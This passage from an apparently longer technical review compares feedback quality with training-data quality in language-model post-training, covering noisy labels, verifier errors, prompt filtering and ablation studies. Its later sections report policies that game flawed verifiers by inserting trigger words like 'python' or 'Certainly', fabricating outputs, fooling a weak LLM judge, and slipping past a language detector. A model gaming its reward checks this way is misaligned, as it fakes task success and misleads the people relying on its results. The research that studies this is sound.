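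A likely reason is that a reward model can learn from a well-labeled pair of mediocre answers, whereas DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Experiments by Pan, Cai and their team support the claim about DPO on a model 50 times as large. The evidence that RLHF still performs well is much weaker and comes from one small policy.

### How many flipped labels a reward model tolerates

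If rough feedback is enough, a reward model should still work well when many of its labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong. At 30 percent, the reward models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their best accuracy. The choice of dataset could matter more than its size, since training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results on part of RewardBench than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

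The accuracy figures look better than they are, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the lowest figure, keeping 78.9 percent of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If that best accuracy was 70 percent, the flipped labels reduced it to about 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset when they found that flipping 30 percent of the labels badly hurt a policy.

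A reward model's scores can also change while its accuracy stays the same. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probability that the chosen answer was better moved toward 50 percent. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the two fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30 percent of the labels flipped.

Lower confidence makes the reward weaker. When flipping 30 percent of the labels reduces an 88 percent preference to 65 percent, a reward model that fits the data gives the better answer a lead of only 0.63 points instead of 2. The better answer still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change. But with β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the better answer's odds by 55 for a lead of 2 points and by only 3.5 for a lead of 0.63. A developer could partly compensate by lowering β, provided that the errors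 are spread evenly. Shen's team measured how well reward models rank answers under noise, but didn't train policies to test how well they would learn from those models.

### Why prompts determine whether feedback carries a signal

In RLVR, even perfect feedback can be useless on the wrong prompt. Suppose that the policy solves a prompt with probability p and that the verifier makes no mistakes. The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The same factor appears in the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises its success rate fastest:

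$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(g_{+}-g_{-}\big)$$

Here g₊ is the average parameter change that would make a correct answer more probable, and g₋ is the same average for incorrect answers. The difference g₊ − g₋ contains what the policy can learn from the prompt, and p(1 − p) scales it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in a large group the factor becomes √(p(1 − p)). Both factors are largest at p = 0.5 and fall to zero when the policy always or never succeeds.

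GRPO also uses finite groups. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, and every advantage is then zero. A developer can keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average.

| Success rate p | Reward variance | All 8 rollouts agree | All 16 rollouts agree | Average rollouts needed for a mixed group |
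|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.16 | 17% | 2.8% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% | 44% | 20 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 100 |

When the policy solves a prompt 95 percent of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts are all correct and provide no training signal, and a more accurate verifier wouldn't help. The most useful prompts also change during training. A prompt with a success rate of 50 percent at the start may reach 95 percent later, when most of its rollouts are wasted.

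*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced dynamic sampling, a filter for this problem. The system samples 16 rollouts for each prompt, drops prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. The developers added their improvements one at a time to a GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 50, and the last 8 points came when they added dynamic sampling.

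The prompt filter brought the largest single gain, but two of the other improvements corrected the feedback. The original reward penalized answers that ran past the length limit even if their reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers raised the score from 30 to 36, and a more gradual length penalty later added another 3 points. Together, these changes to the reward added 9 points, compared with 8 from the prompt filter. The developers tested only one order of additions, and a different order might have split the gains differently. They had also rewritten their problems to have whole-number answers, which made verifier mistakes less likely.

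Later work questions what the filter does to hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which objects that the filter leaves mostly prompts of medium difficulty, gives hard prompts more rollouts instead of dropping them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that the filter does more to teach the policy to avoid wrong answers it has seen than to reinforce rare correct ones. For example, with eight rollouts and a success rate of 5 percent, filtering out uniform groups makes the average penalty on a wrong rollout 3.3 times as large and leaves the average boost for a correct one almost unchanged. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the filter held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The arithmetic explains why some prompts are useless at a given moment, but not how a developer should replace them.

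### Small sets of well-chosen prompts

Other researchers choose the prompts before the main training run. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,523 mathematics problems and recorded the reward on each problem in every pass through the data. They then scored problem i by how closely its rewards followed the average:

$$s_i = 1-\frac{\sum_k (r_i^k-r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}{\sum_k (1-r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}$$

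In this formula, k counts the passes, r_i^k is the reward on problem i in pass k, and r_avg^k is the average over all problems. A problem that the model solves in every pass scores zero. Li's team kept the 1,389 problems with scores above 0.6, which the model learned at about the same pace as the dataset as a whole.

The researchers started again from the original model and trained it with RL on the selected problems. It then averaged 58.1 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 57.0 percent after training on the full dataset and 49.4 percent after training on 1,389 randomly selected problems. The lead over the full dataset is too small to mean much, because two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, but the lead over the random selection is substantial. The researchers also tried SFT on s1, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen example solutions that had worked well on a 32-billion-parameter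 model. Their smaller model's score fell from 40.5 percent before any training to 38.0 percent, so data that is good for one model can evidently be bad for another.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reduces the dataset to a single problem and reports results that match RLVR with thousands. The paper concludes that the base model could already reason and needed only a small push to use that ability. This strongly supports the idea that RL draws out existing skill, and some models have improved even with random rewards. It gives weaker support for spending the budget on prompts, because if one problem can produce the same results as thousands, most of the others added little. The experiment also did not reduce the need for feedback in the same way, since the verifier still had to judge every rollout on that problem.

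Careful selection may also help less as models improve. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared a high-quality set of example solutions with a lower-quality one and observed that the better set's advantage was smaller for more capable models.

### Choosing good data takes a judge

Nearly all these studies needed some way to judge which data was good. Pan, Cai and their team ranked answers with a reward model. Li and colleagues selected prompts by the rewards from an earlier training run, and DAPO's filter uses the verifier's results on current rollouts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes similar steps behind LIMO, another small set of example solutions. LIMO's developers sampled solutions to 2,125 mathematics problems from three models, kept the highest-scoring solution to each, and trained on the 800 that ranked best. *DSPO* (2025), which uses a filter like DAPO's, describes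 the filtering as curating a high-quality dataset for each update.

Some of what these researchers credit to data quality therefore comes from earlier feedback. Morimura and colleagues show this most directly with their method, filtered DPO. Before each pass through the data, a reward model scores the chosen answer in every pair and a new answer from the policy, and the method drops the pair if the new answer scores higher. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on the mixed dataset did as well as ordinary DPO on the high-quality one. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, it raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.3 to 62.8 percent.

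A defender of the data-first view can reply that selecting examples requires a less reliable judge than RL does. Morimura's team make this argument for their filter, which uses the reward model to remove examples but never trains the policy to score higher on it. Suppose that half the answers in a pool are good and that a judge is right about 80 percent of the good answers and 80 percent of the bad ones. Then 80 percent of the accepted answers are good, and the judge's mistakes don't increase while a model learns to imitate the accepted answers. In RL, the policy could learn which bad answers the judge accepts and produce more of them.

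Selection still passes on any consistent bias in the method used to select. Zhou and colleagues used votes to pick answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and accepted only top answers with a score of at least 10. They chose Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there were often jokes or trolling, and selecting by votes would have taught LIMA to joke when people wanted help.

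However, feedback on individual answers cannot account for everything that makes a dataset good. Zhou's team compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. They considered the answers in both sets excellent, so a judge who scored answers one at a time would have had no reason to prefer the Stack Exchange set. But the wikiHow prompts were all of one kind, and the model trained on the more varied Stack Exchange prompts gave clearly better answers. The sources differed in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

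## The view that the kind of error decides

Researchers who hold the third view reject any general ranking of feedback and training data, because an error rate alone is a poor predictor of the harm the errors will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and the model's accuracy rose from 16 to 87 percent. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers only if they contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 2 percent. The model could learn to get wrong answers accepted by writing "python", but it had no way to make the random errors more likely.

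### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a checking server loses one submission in 20 and records each lost one as a fail, all kinds of correct answer are equally likely to be marked wrong, and the false-negative rate stays the same however the policy changes during training.

A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer. The character-matching verifier that rejects "0.5" makes a systematic error, and so does a sound verifier with a wrong reference answer. Systematic error rates can change during training even when the verifier stays the same. For example, if the policy stops writing decimals, the character-matching verifier makes fewer mistakes.

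Exploitable errors are systematic false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, a judge might accept any answer that begins with "Certainly". The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. When Egashira's team had a verifier accept any answer whose length was within a certain interval, the policy usually had trouble producing answers of that length. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30 percent and training was merely slower.

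### What random errors do to the update

The effect of random errors follows from a short calculation. Let r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let r be the reward that the verifier returns. A good answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate. A bad answer gets it with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. One line covers both cases:

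$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})\,r^* = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

The factor J is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The constant FPR is part of every expected reward and also of the mean, so it cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_i-\bar r \mid r^*\,] = J\,(r_i^*-\bar r^*)$$

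On average, each rollout gets the same push as with a perfect verifier, multiplied by J.

A verifier with a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent has a J of 0.7. Its expected reward is 0.8 for a correct rollout and 0.1 for a wrong one, so a group of ten rollouts with four correct has an expected mean of 0.38. Subtracting that mean leaves +0.42 for correct rollouts and −0.28 for wrong ones, exactly 70 percent of the +0.6 and −0.4 that a perfect verifier would give. The verifier still rejects one correct answer in five. But it rejects every type of correct answer at the same rate, so over many prompts these mistakes don't teach the policy to prefer any particular type.

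Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole GRPO run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a good or a bad answer to a prompt, and each training step is small. If p is the policy's success rate on the prompt, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma^2=q(1-q), \qquad q=\text{FPR}+J\,p$$

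Here η is the learning rate, q is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the success rate rises toward 100 percent when J is positive, falls toward zero when J is negative, and has no systematic tendency to move when J is zero. Rad's team call this "rate, not fate": random noise with a positive J changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

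Normalization, the division by σ, doesn't change the direction but makes the slowdown uneven. With the error rates from the example, a prompt with a success rate of 40 percent improves at 71 percent of the speed it would reach with clean rewards, and a prompt with a success rate of 95 percent improves at only 36 percent. At a high success rate, clean rewards are nearly all 1, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it amplifies the few rewards that differ. Noisy rewards still vary, so they are amplified much less. Late in training, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the length of the run, if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, and in proportion to 1/t² if it never does.

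Clipping, which limits how far a single update can go, doesn't change the direction or speed of learning in this model as long as the steps are small. With a KL penalty, the success rate settles above the reference model's when J is positive and below it when J is negative, without reaching 100 percent or zero. The penalty can therefore prevent total collapse, but it can't make a misleading verifier useful. Noise also affects where the success rate settles, because a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward relative to the penalty. "Rate, not fate" therefore applies only to training without a KL penalty.

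Rad and colleagues tested the model without that penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems, and flipped the test results at random in chosen proportions. The model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
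|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order of the results matches the prediction, including the change at J = 0. The claim about a common endpoint remains untested because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the formula suggests, since training at J = 0.3 gained only two or three points in the same time. Rad's team suspect that a failing policy writes longer answers, which the system cuts off and scores as zero, and that this would lower the effective J further.

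The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do somewhat more harm than false negatives. The paper attributes this to the difference between 1/t² and 1/t, but that difference would favor the run without false negatives, which did worse. The full formula fits the result better. For a prompt that the policy solves 13 percent of the time, it predicts that learning with large groups is more than twice as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. With the false negatives, the verifier accepts very few answers, and normalization amplifies those few.

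### How much random flipping a policy survives

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported an unusually high tolerance for noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every correct rollout got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40 percent of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. Training collapsed when 50 percent were reversed, because the reward then carries no information.

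Reversing 40 percent of the rewards gives a J of 0.2, so the model should still learn, only about five times more slowly. The noisy runs did learn, but they converged quickly and leveled off within 150 steps. The researchers think a strong model's wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them does some good. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent, then declined as the policy rechecked its work for so long that it ran out of space before answering.

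That experiment makes the 72 percent less impressive. If a reward that ignores correctness can take the model to 70 percent, most of the rise from 5 percent didn't depend on accurate verdicts. Clean rewards added 5.6 points beyond that level and noisy ones added 1.8, so the noise may have removed about two-thirds of the benefit of correct feedback. These are peak scores, so the proportion is rough. Noise tolerance also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards, and Lv's team describe its noise tolerance as poor.

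Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected scattered flips among the rollouts to be too mild a test. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found signs of the opposite. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and sampled 16 programs per problem. They flipped test results at a rate of 10 percent in four patterns. The scores are the highest average share of tests passed on held-out problems.

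| What each random decision flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| One test result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All test results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Flipping every result in a group did less harm in both models than flipping the results of single programs. A whole-group flip changes the sign of each advantage but keeps its size, so a group's advantages are either all correct or all reversed. If such flips happen with probability e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the clean one. Flipping single programs can leave correct and incorrect results in the same group. At a rate of 10 percent, 81 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one misgraded program, which changes the mean and standard deviation used to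 compute the advantages of all the others. But most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Plesner's team studied whole-group flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 with 20 percent of groups flipped and 0.870 with 30 percent. It dropped to 0.806 at 40 percent and to 0.355 at 50 percent, where the runs varied greatly. The small losses at 20 and 30 percent are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at 20 percent, and from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.2 at 30 percent. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs. All the scores come from the same 90 validation problems, each worth 1.1 points, and another set of problems might give different results.

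The setup also made the reward errors easier for the policy to overcome. Each problem came up more than 30 times in the 260 steps, and whether its rewards were reversed was drawn at random each time, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass usually had correct rewards on the next. A real verifier that misjudges certain problems would make the same mistake on every pass.

Plesner and colleagues came closer to real errors by replacing the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's score peaked at 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the policy's score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This judge recognized more than 90 percent of the correct results but also accepted many incorrect ones. Its policy did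 worse than the one trained with the verifier that reversed 40 percent of all groups, which peaked at 0.817. Plesner's team ran each judge only once and measured it on the answers of its own policy, so they can't tell which of its errors caused the damage. The pattern is consistent with the policy having learned to write programs that merely looked correct to the judge.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

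Egashira and colleagues ran experiments to find out which errors cause such damage. They trained the policy to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always determine the right answer to these problems, so they could build specific errors into the verifier and still track the policy's true success rate at every step. They used DAPO's version of GRPO and trained for 500 steps, with new problems throughout.

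They distinguish three harmful outcomes. In a *delay*, the true success rate lags behind that of a clean run but ends up about as high. In a *plateau*, it rises and then levels off well below the clean run's rate. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved on a single attempt.

| Error built into the verifier | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Outcome |
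|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% | 82.2% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 80.0% | 84.1% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 93.0% | 85.2% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the correct value | 54.3% | 69.2% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% | Plateau |
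| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% | Collapse |

In one of these runs, the errors may have done more than delay learning. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind the clean run when the verifier rejected half its correct answers, and only longer training could show whether the gap would close. Even so, all the random errors did far less harm than the systematic false positives.

Systematic false negatives usually did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them while still answering correctly. Egashira's team tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policy can avoid the error only if it depends on something in the answer.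 If a verifier rejects every answer to a certain class of prompts, the policy learns nothing from those prompts.

Systematic false positives reward the policy for the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. When the verifier accepted approximate values, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. The policy had learned to get close to the answer, and nearly every rollout got a reward of 1, which left almost no training signal to make its answers exact.

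The researchers then halved the accepted range, so the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value. The narrower range led to fewer verifier mistakes at the start, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors consistently pushed the policy toward guessing too high or too low, while errors on both sides did not.

### Why one word does more damage than another

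The words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects, although the verifier treated them identically, because rewarding a word also rewards whatever else the policy tends to do when it uses that word. The policy put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and mostly continued with correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

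Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

S_t is the set of rollouts that contain the pattern, and A* is the advantage that each would get from an error-free verifier. The value is positive if rollouts with the pattern are correct more often than the others in their groups, and negative if they are correct less often. The second cause they identify is initial frequency, meaning how often the pattern appears before training. They tested both by building verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase, and training a separate model for each of about 60 phrases. Four of them illustrate the possible combinations:

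| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The common phrase "Reason step by", which had a negative conditional advantage, led to collapse. It comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions over and over without giving an answer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether common or rare, because they spread along with the correct reasoning in which they usually appeared. "Let me verify" was rare and was associated with wrong answers, so it disappeared as the policy improved, and the error did almost no damage.

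The phrase's initial frequency matters partly because the policy is learning the arithmetic and the phrase at the same time. An answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while an answer without it earns 1 only if it is correct. For a policy that solves 20 percent of problems, adding the phrase raises the average reward from 0.2 to 1. Once the policy solves 90 percent, the phrase adds only 0.1. If the phrase is rare at first, the policy may learn the arithmetic before it produces the phrase often enough for the reward to make it common.

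These results also show the limits of J. The verifier that accepted any answer containing "reason step by" never rejected a correct answer and at first accepted only about 15 percent of wrong ones, so its J started at roughly 0.85. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5 and trained a far better policy. J can't fall below zero without false negatives, yet the success rate collapsed under the first verifier. The rule about J's sign assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Here, wrong answers containing the phrase were always rewarded, so a policy that used the phrase got the same reward whether or not its answers were correct.

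An exploitable error also has to be consistent to cause total collapse. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50 percent, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with clean rewards.

### Whether anyone can know the kind of error in advance

The main objection to this view is that, in practice, a developer without a perfect verifier may learn that an error is exploitable only after the policy has exploited it. Egashira's team could classify their errors because they had introduced them, and they could compute a conditional advantage because they had a perfect verifier for comparison. A developer with a perfect verifier would normally just train with it.

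The harm also depends on the policy, so inspecting the verifier isn't enough either. Egashira and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models had no effect on it. But the verifier that accepted approximate values, which had caused only a plateau before, now led to collapse at most settings. Real verifiers may also have several faults at once. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the one that accepted "Certainly", and gave the rejection priority, Qwen's training was only delayed, while OLMo's collapsed completely.

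A defender of this view can answer that it still helps to know which way a verifier tends to err, and developers often know this even if they can't list its mistakes. A strict rule that compares final answers errs mostly by rejecting correct ones, whereas a lenient judge accepts more wrong ones. In these experiments, policies trained with false rejections did much better than policies trained with false acceptances. The advice to prefer a strict rule fails where the rule rejects nearly everything on some class of prompts.

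The evidence is also narrow. All four studies altered the verdicts and left the prompts and example answers alone, so their results don't show how the damage compares with the damage from bad data. Rad and colleagues used one Qwen model on Python, and the main results from Lv's and Plesner's teams also come from Qwen models, on mathematics and programming. This reliance on Qwen matters because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that methods for training Qwen2.5 with noisy or even random rewards don't transfer to Llama or OLMo. The OLMo results on arithmetic are the best evidence that tolerance for random errors isn't limited to Qwen, and Egashira's team saw the same three outcomes in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

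There is less evidence from other models and subjects. Plesner's team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Python problems, and its peak scores with noise ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, compared with 0.658 for clean rewards. They ran each noise level only once, and the scores later fell well below their peaks even with clean rewards. They also trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions, where it peaked at 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30 percent of groups flipped. They again ran each setting only once, and the model had started at 0.540, so even clean rewards added just six points.

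## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

A direct way to compare feedback with training data is to improve one ingredient, leave the others alone and measure how much the trained policy improves. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues did this with four ingredients of preference training. They found that preference data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Their models are old, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest, but the difficulties in interpreting them also affect newer studies.

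### Four ingredients on one model

The experiments started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 that had already been through SFT. The team tested every trained policy on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, then averaged the six category scores to get an overall score. Tülu 2 itself scored 56.8.

| Ingredient | What changed | Average score |
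|---|---|---|
| Preference data | DPO on each of 14 datasets | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm | PPO instead of DPO, on five datasets | Gains of 0.1 to 1.2, with a mean of 0.7 |
| Reward model | PPO with four reward models of 13 or 70 billion parameters | From 61.6 to 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | More mathematics and coding prompts, with each of the four reward models | Losses of 0.3 to 0.7 |

The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models. Training on it raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3 and the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point, so preference training mostly changed how the model answered.

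The four reward models scored between 61.0 and 79.8 on RewardBench, but the policies trained with them differed much less. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. When Ivison's team used the reward models only to pick the best of 16 answers from Tülu 2, the gains ranged from 5.8 to 10.3 points on the benchmarks with longer answers. The reward models therefore differed in how well they recognized good answers, but little of that difference appeared in the policies after PPO training.

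Prompts mattered more when the team trained for a single skill. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 to 62 percent. The best run on general prompts reached 58 percent, so the matched prompts account for roughly 4 of the 16 points.

### Why the ranking does not settle the question

An ingredient looks important when the tested versions of it differ widely. The preference datasets ranged from scraped forum votes to GPT-4's scores, and the two lowest averages came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. Training on its 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which alone lowers the overall average by 5.6 points. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8.

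The reward models were much more alike, since all four had learned at least partly from UltraFeedback. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, compared reward models that differed more. They used PPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each of four reward models of about the same size. On a cleaned set of test pairs, the worst reward model scored the better answer higher 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance, and the best did so 78 percent of the time. Human judges preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's chosen answer in 51 percent of comparisons after training with the worst reward model and in 80 percent after training with the best. A developer who read only this experiment would rank the reward model among the most important ingredients.

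Ivison's PPO runs also suggest that feedback matters more than the ranking implies. For each of the five datasets in the algorithm comparison, the team trained a reward model on the dataset's pairs and used its prompts for the rollouts, so the dataset could affect the policy only through the reward model's scores and those prompts. The average scores still ranged from 55.9 with Chatbot Arena to 62.2 with UltraFeedback. With DPO, which trains on the stored answers, the five datasets ranked in the same order and the range was also 6.3 points.

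This makes it unlikely that imitating better answers explains most of the difference between datasets. Much of the apparent effect of preference data in the ranking seems to come from differences in reward model quality. But the stored answers also determine what a reward model can learn, so the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the answers.

Dataset size explains less of the difference in scores. Ivison's team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for the PPO comparison. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs lowered the DPO average from 57.8 to 56.7, and cutting HH-RLHF from 158,530 lowered it from 58.1 to 57.8. Training on UltraFeedback gave an average of 61.0 with the same number of pairs, and HelpSteer, with only 9,270, did as well as all of HH-RLHF.

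Changing one ingredient at a time also hides cases where the effect of one ingredient depends on another. The GSM8K prompts helped most with the 70-billion-parameter reward models. But with the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, replacing all the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics prompts, even those from GSM8K, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because the reward model scored responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

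The starting model can also change the result. When Ivison's team repeated part of the work on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the prompts with extra mathematics and coding reduced the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below the model's score of 61.3 before preference training. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. This was one run, and the drop may have had another cause, but it is larger than any difference between reward models in the study, and it followed a change to the prompts, the ingredient the team ranked last.

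Several of the other differences are small enough to be chance. The paper reports two averages for the same PPO set-up, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a later test of training speed. That half-point gap is most of PPO's average advantage over DPO and nearly half the range across reward models. PPO's advantage is still more credible than a single difference of that size because it appeared on all five datasets.

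### Labels and answers within one dataset

Besides ranking whole datasets, Ivison and colleagues conclude from two comparisons within UltraFeedback that the quality of the preferences, meaning the choice of which answer is better, matters more than the quality of the answers. This claim bears most directly on how feedback quality compares with training data quality.

GPT-4 gave every UltraFeedback answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. The team built one set of pairs from the overall scores and another from the average of the separate scores. DPO reached 60.3 with the overall scores and 61.0 with the averaged scores. This is the cleanest test of labels in the study because the prompts and the number of pairs stayed the same. But some of the answers changed too, because the scores determined which answers went into each pair as well as which one counted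 as better. The 0.7-point gain is also close to the half-point difference between the two scores reported for one PPO set-up.

The other comparison varied which models wrote the answers. The team sorted the 17 models into strong, middle and weak groups and built 10,000 pairs from each group's answers. Each pair matched the best-scoring answer to a prompt, as the chosen one, with a random lower-scoring answer, as the rejected one. DPO on the three sets gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so answers from stronger models brought no clear benefit. The team took this to mean that GPT-4's judgements mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers.

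That conclusion doesn't follow, because GPT-4's scores decided every pair in all three groups, so the quality of the labels never changed. The result is evidence that the strength of the answering models had little effect here, but it doesn't show what worse labels would have done. The experiment also had little room to find an effect, since the three sets raised the starting score by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the full dataset.

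Better answers may also have made the labels less reliable. GPT-4's average scores for the two best models were 4.50 and 4.48, so there may often have been little basis for preferring one answer to the other. In the weak group, average scores went down to 2.57, and the differences were probably easier to see. If so, the strong group had better answers but noisier labels, and the two effects could have canceled out. Pan, Cai and their team later found a large benefit from higher-quality chosen answers when a reward model's ranking decided every label, though mainly in conversation.

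The same appendix reports that the source of the prompts matters more than the strength of the answering models. Averages ranged from 56.7 to 58.9 across six prompt sources, but the source with the lowest average had 811 prompts and the one with the highest had almost 21,000. The two sources with about 10,000 prompts each differed by 0.5 points, less than the 0.8-point difference between the strong and middle groups of models.

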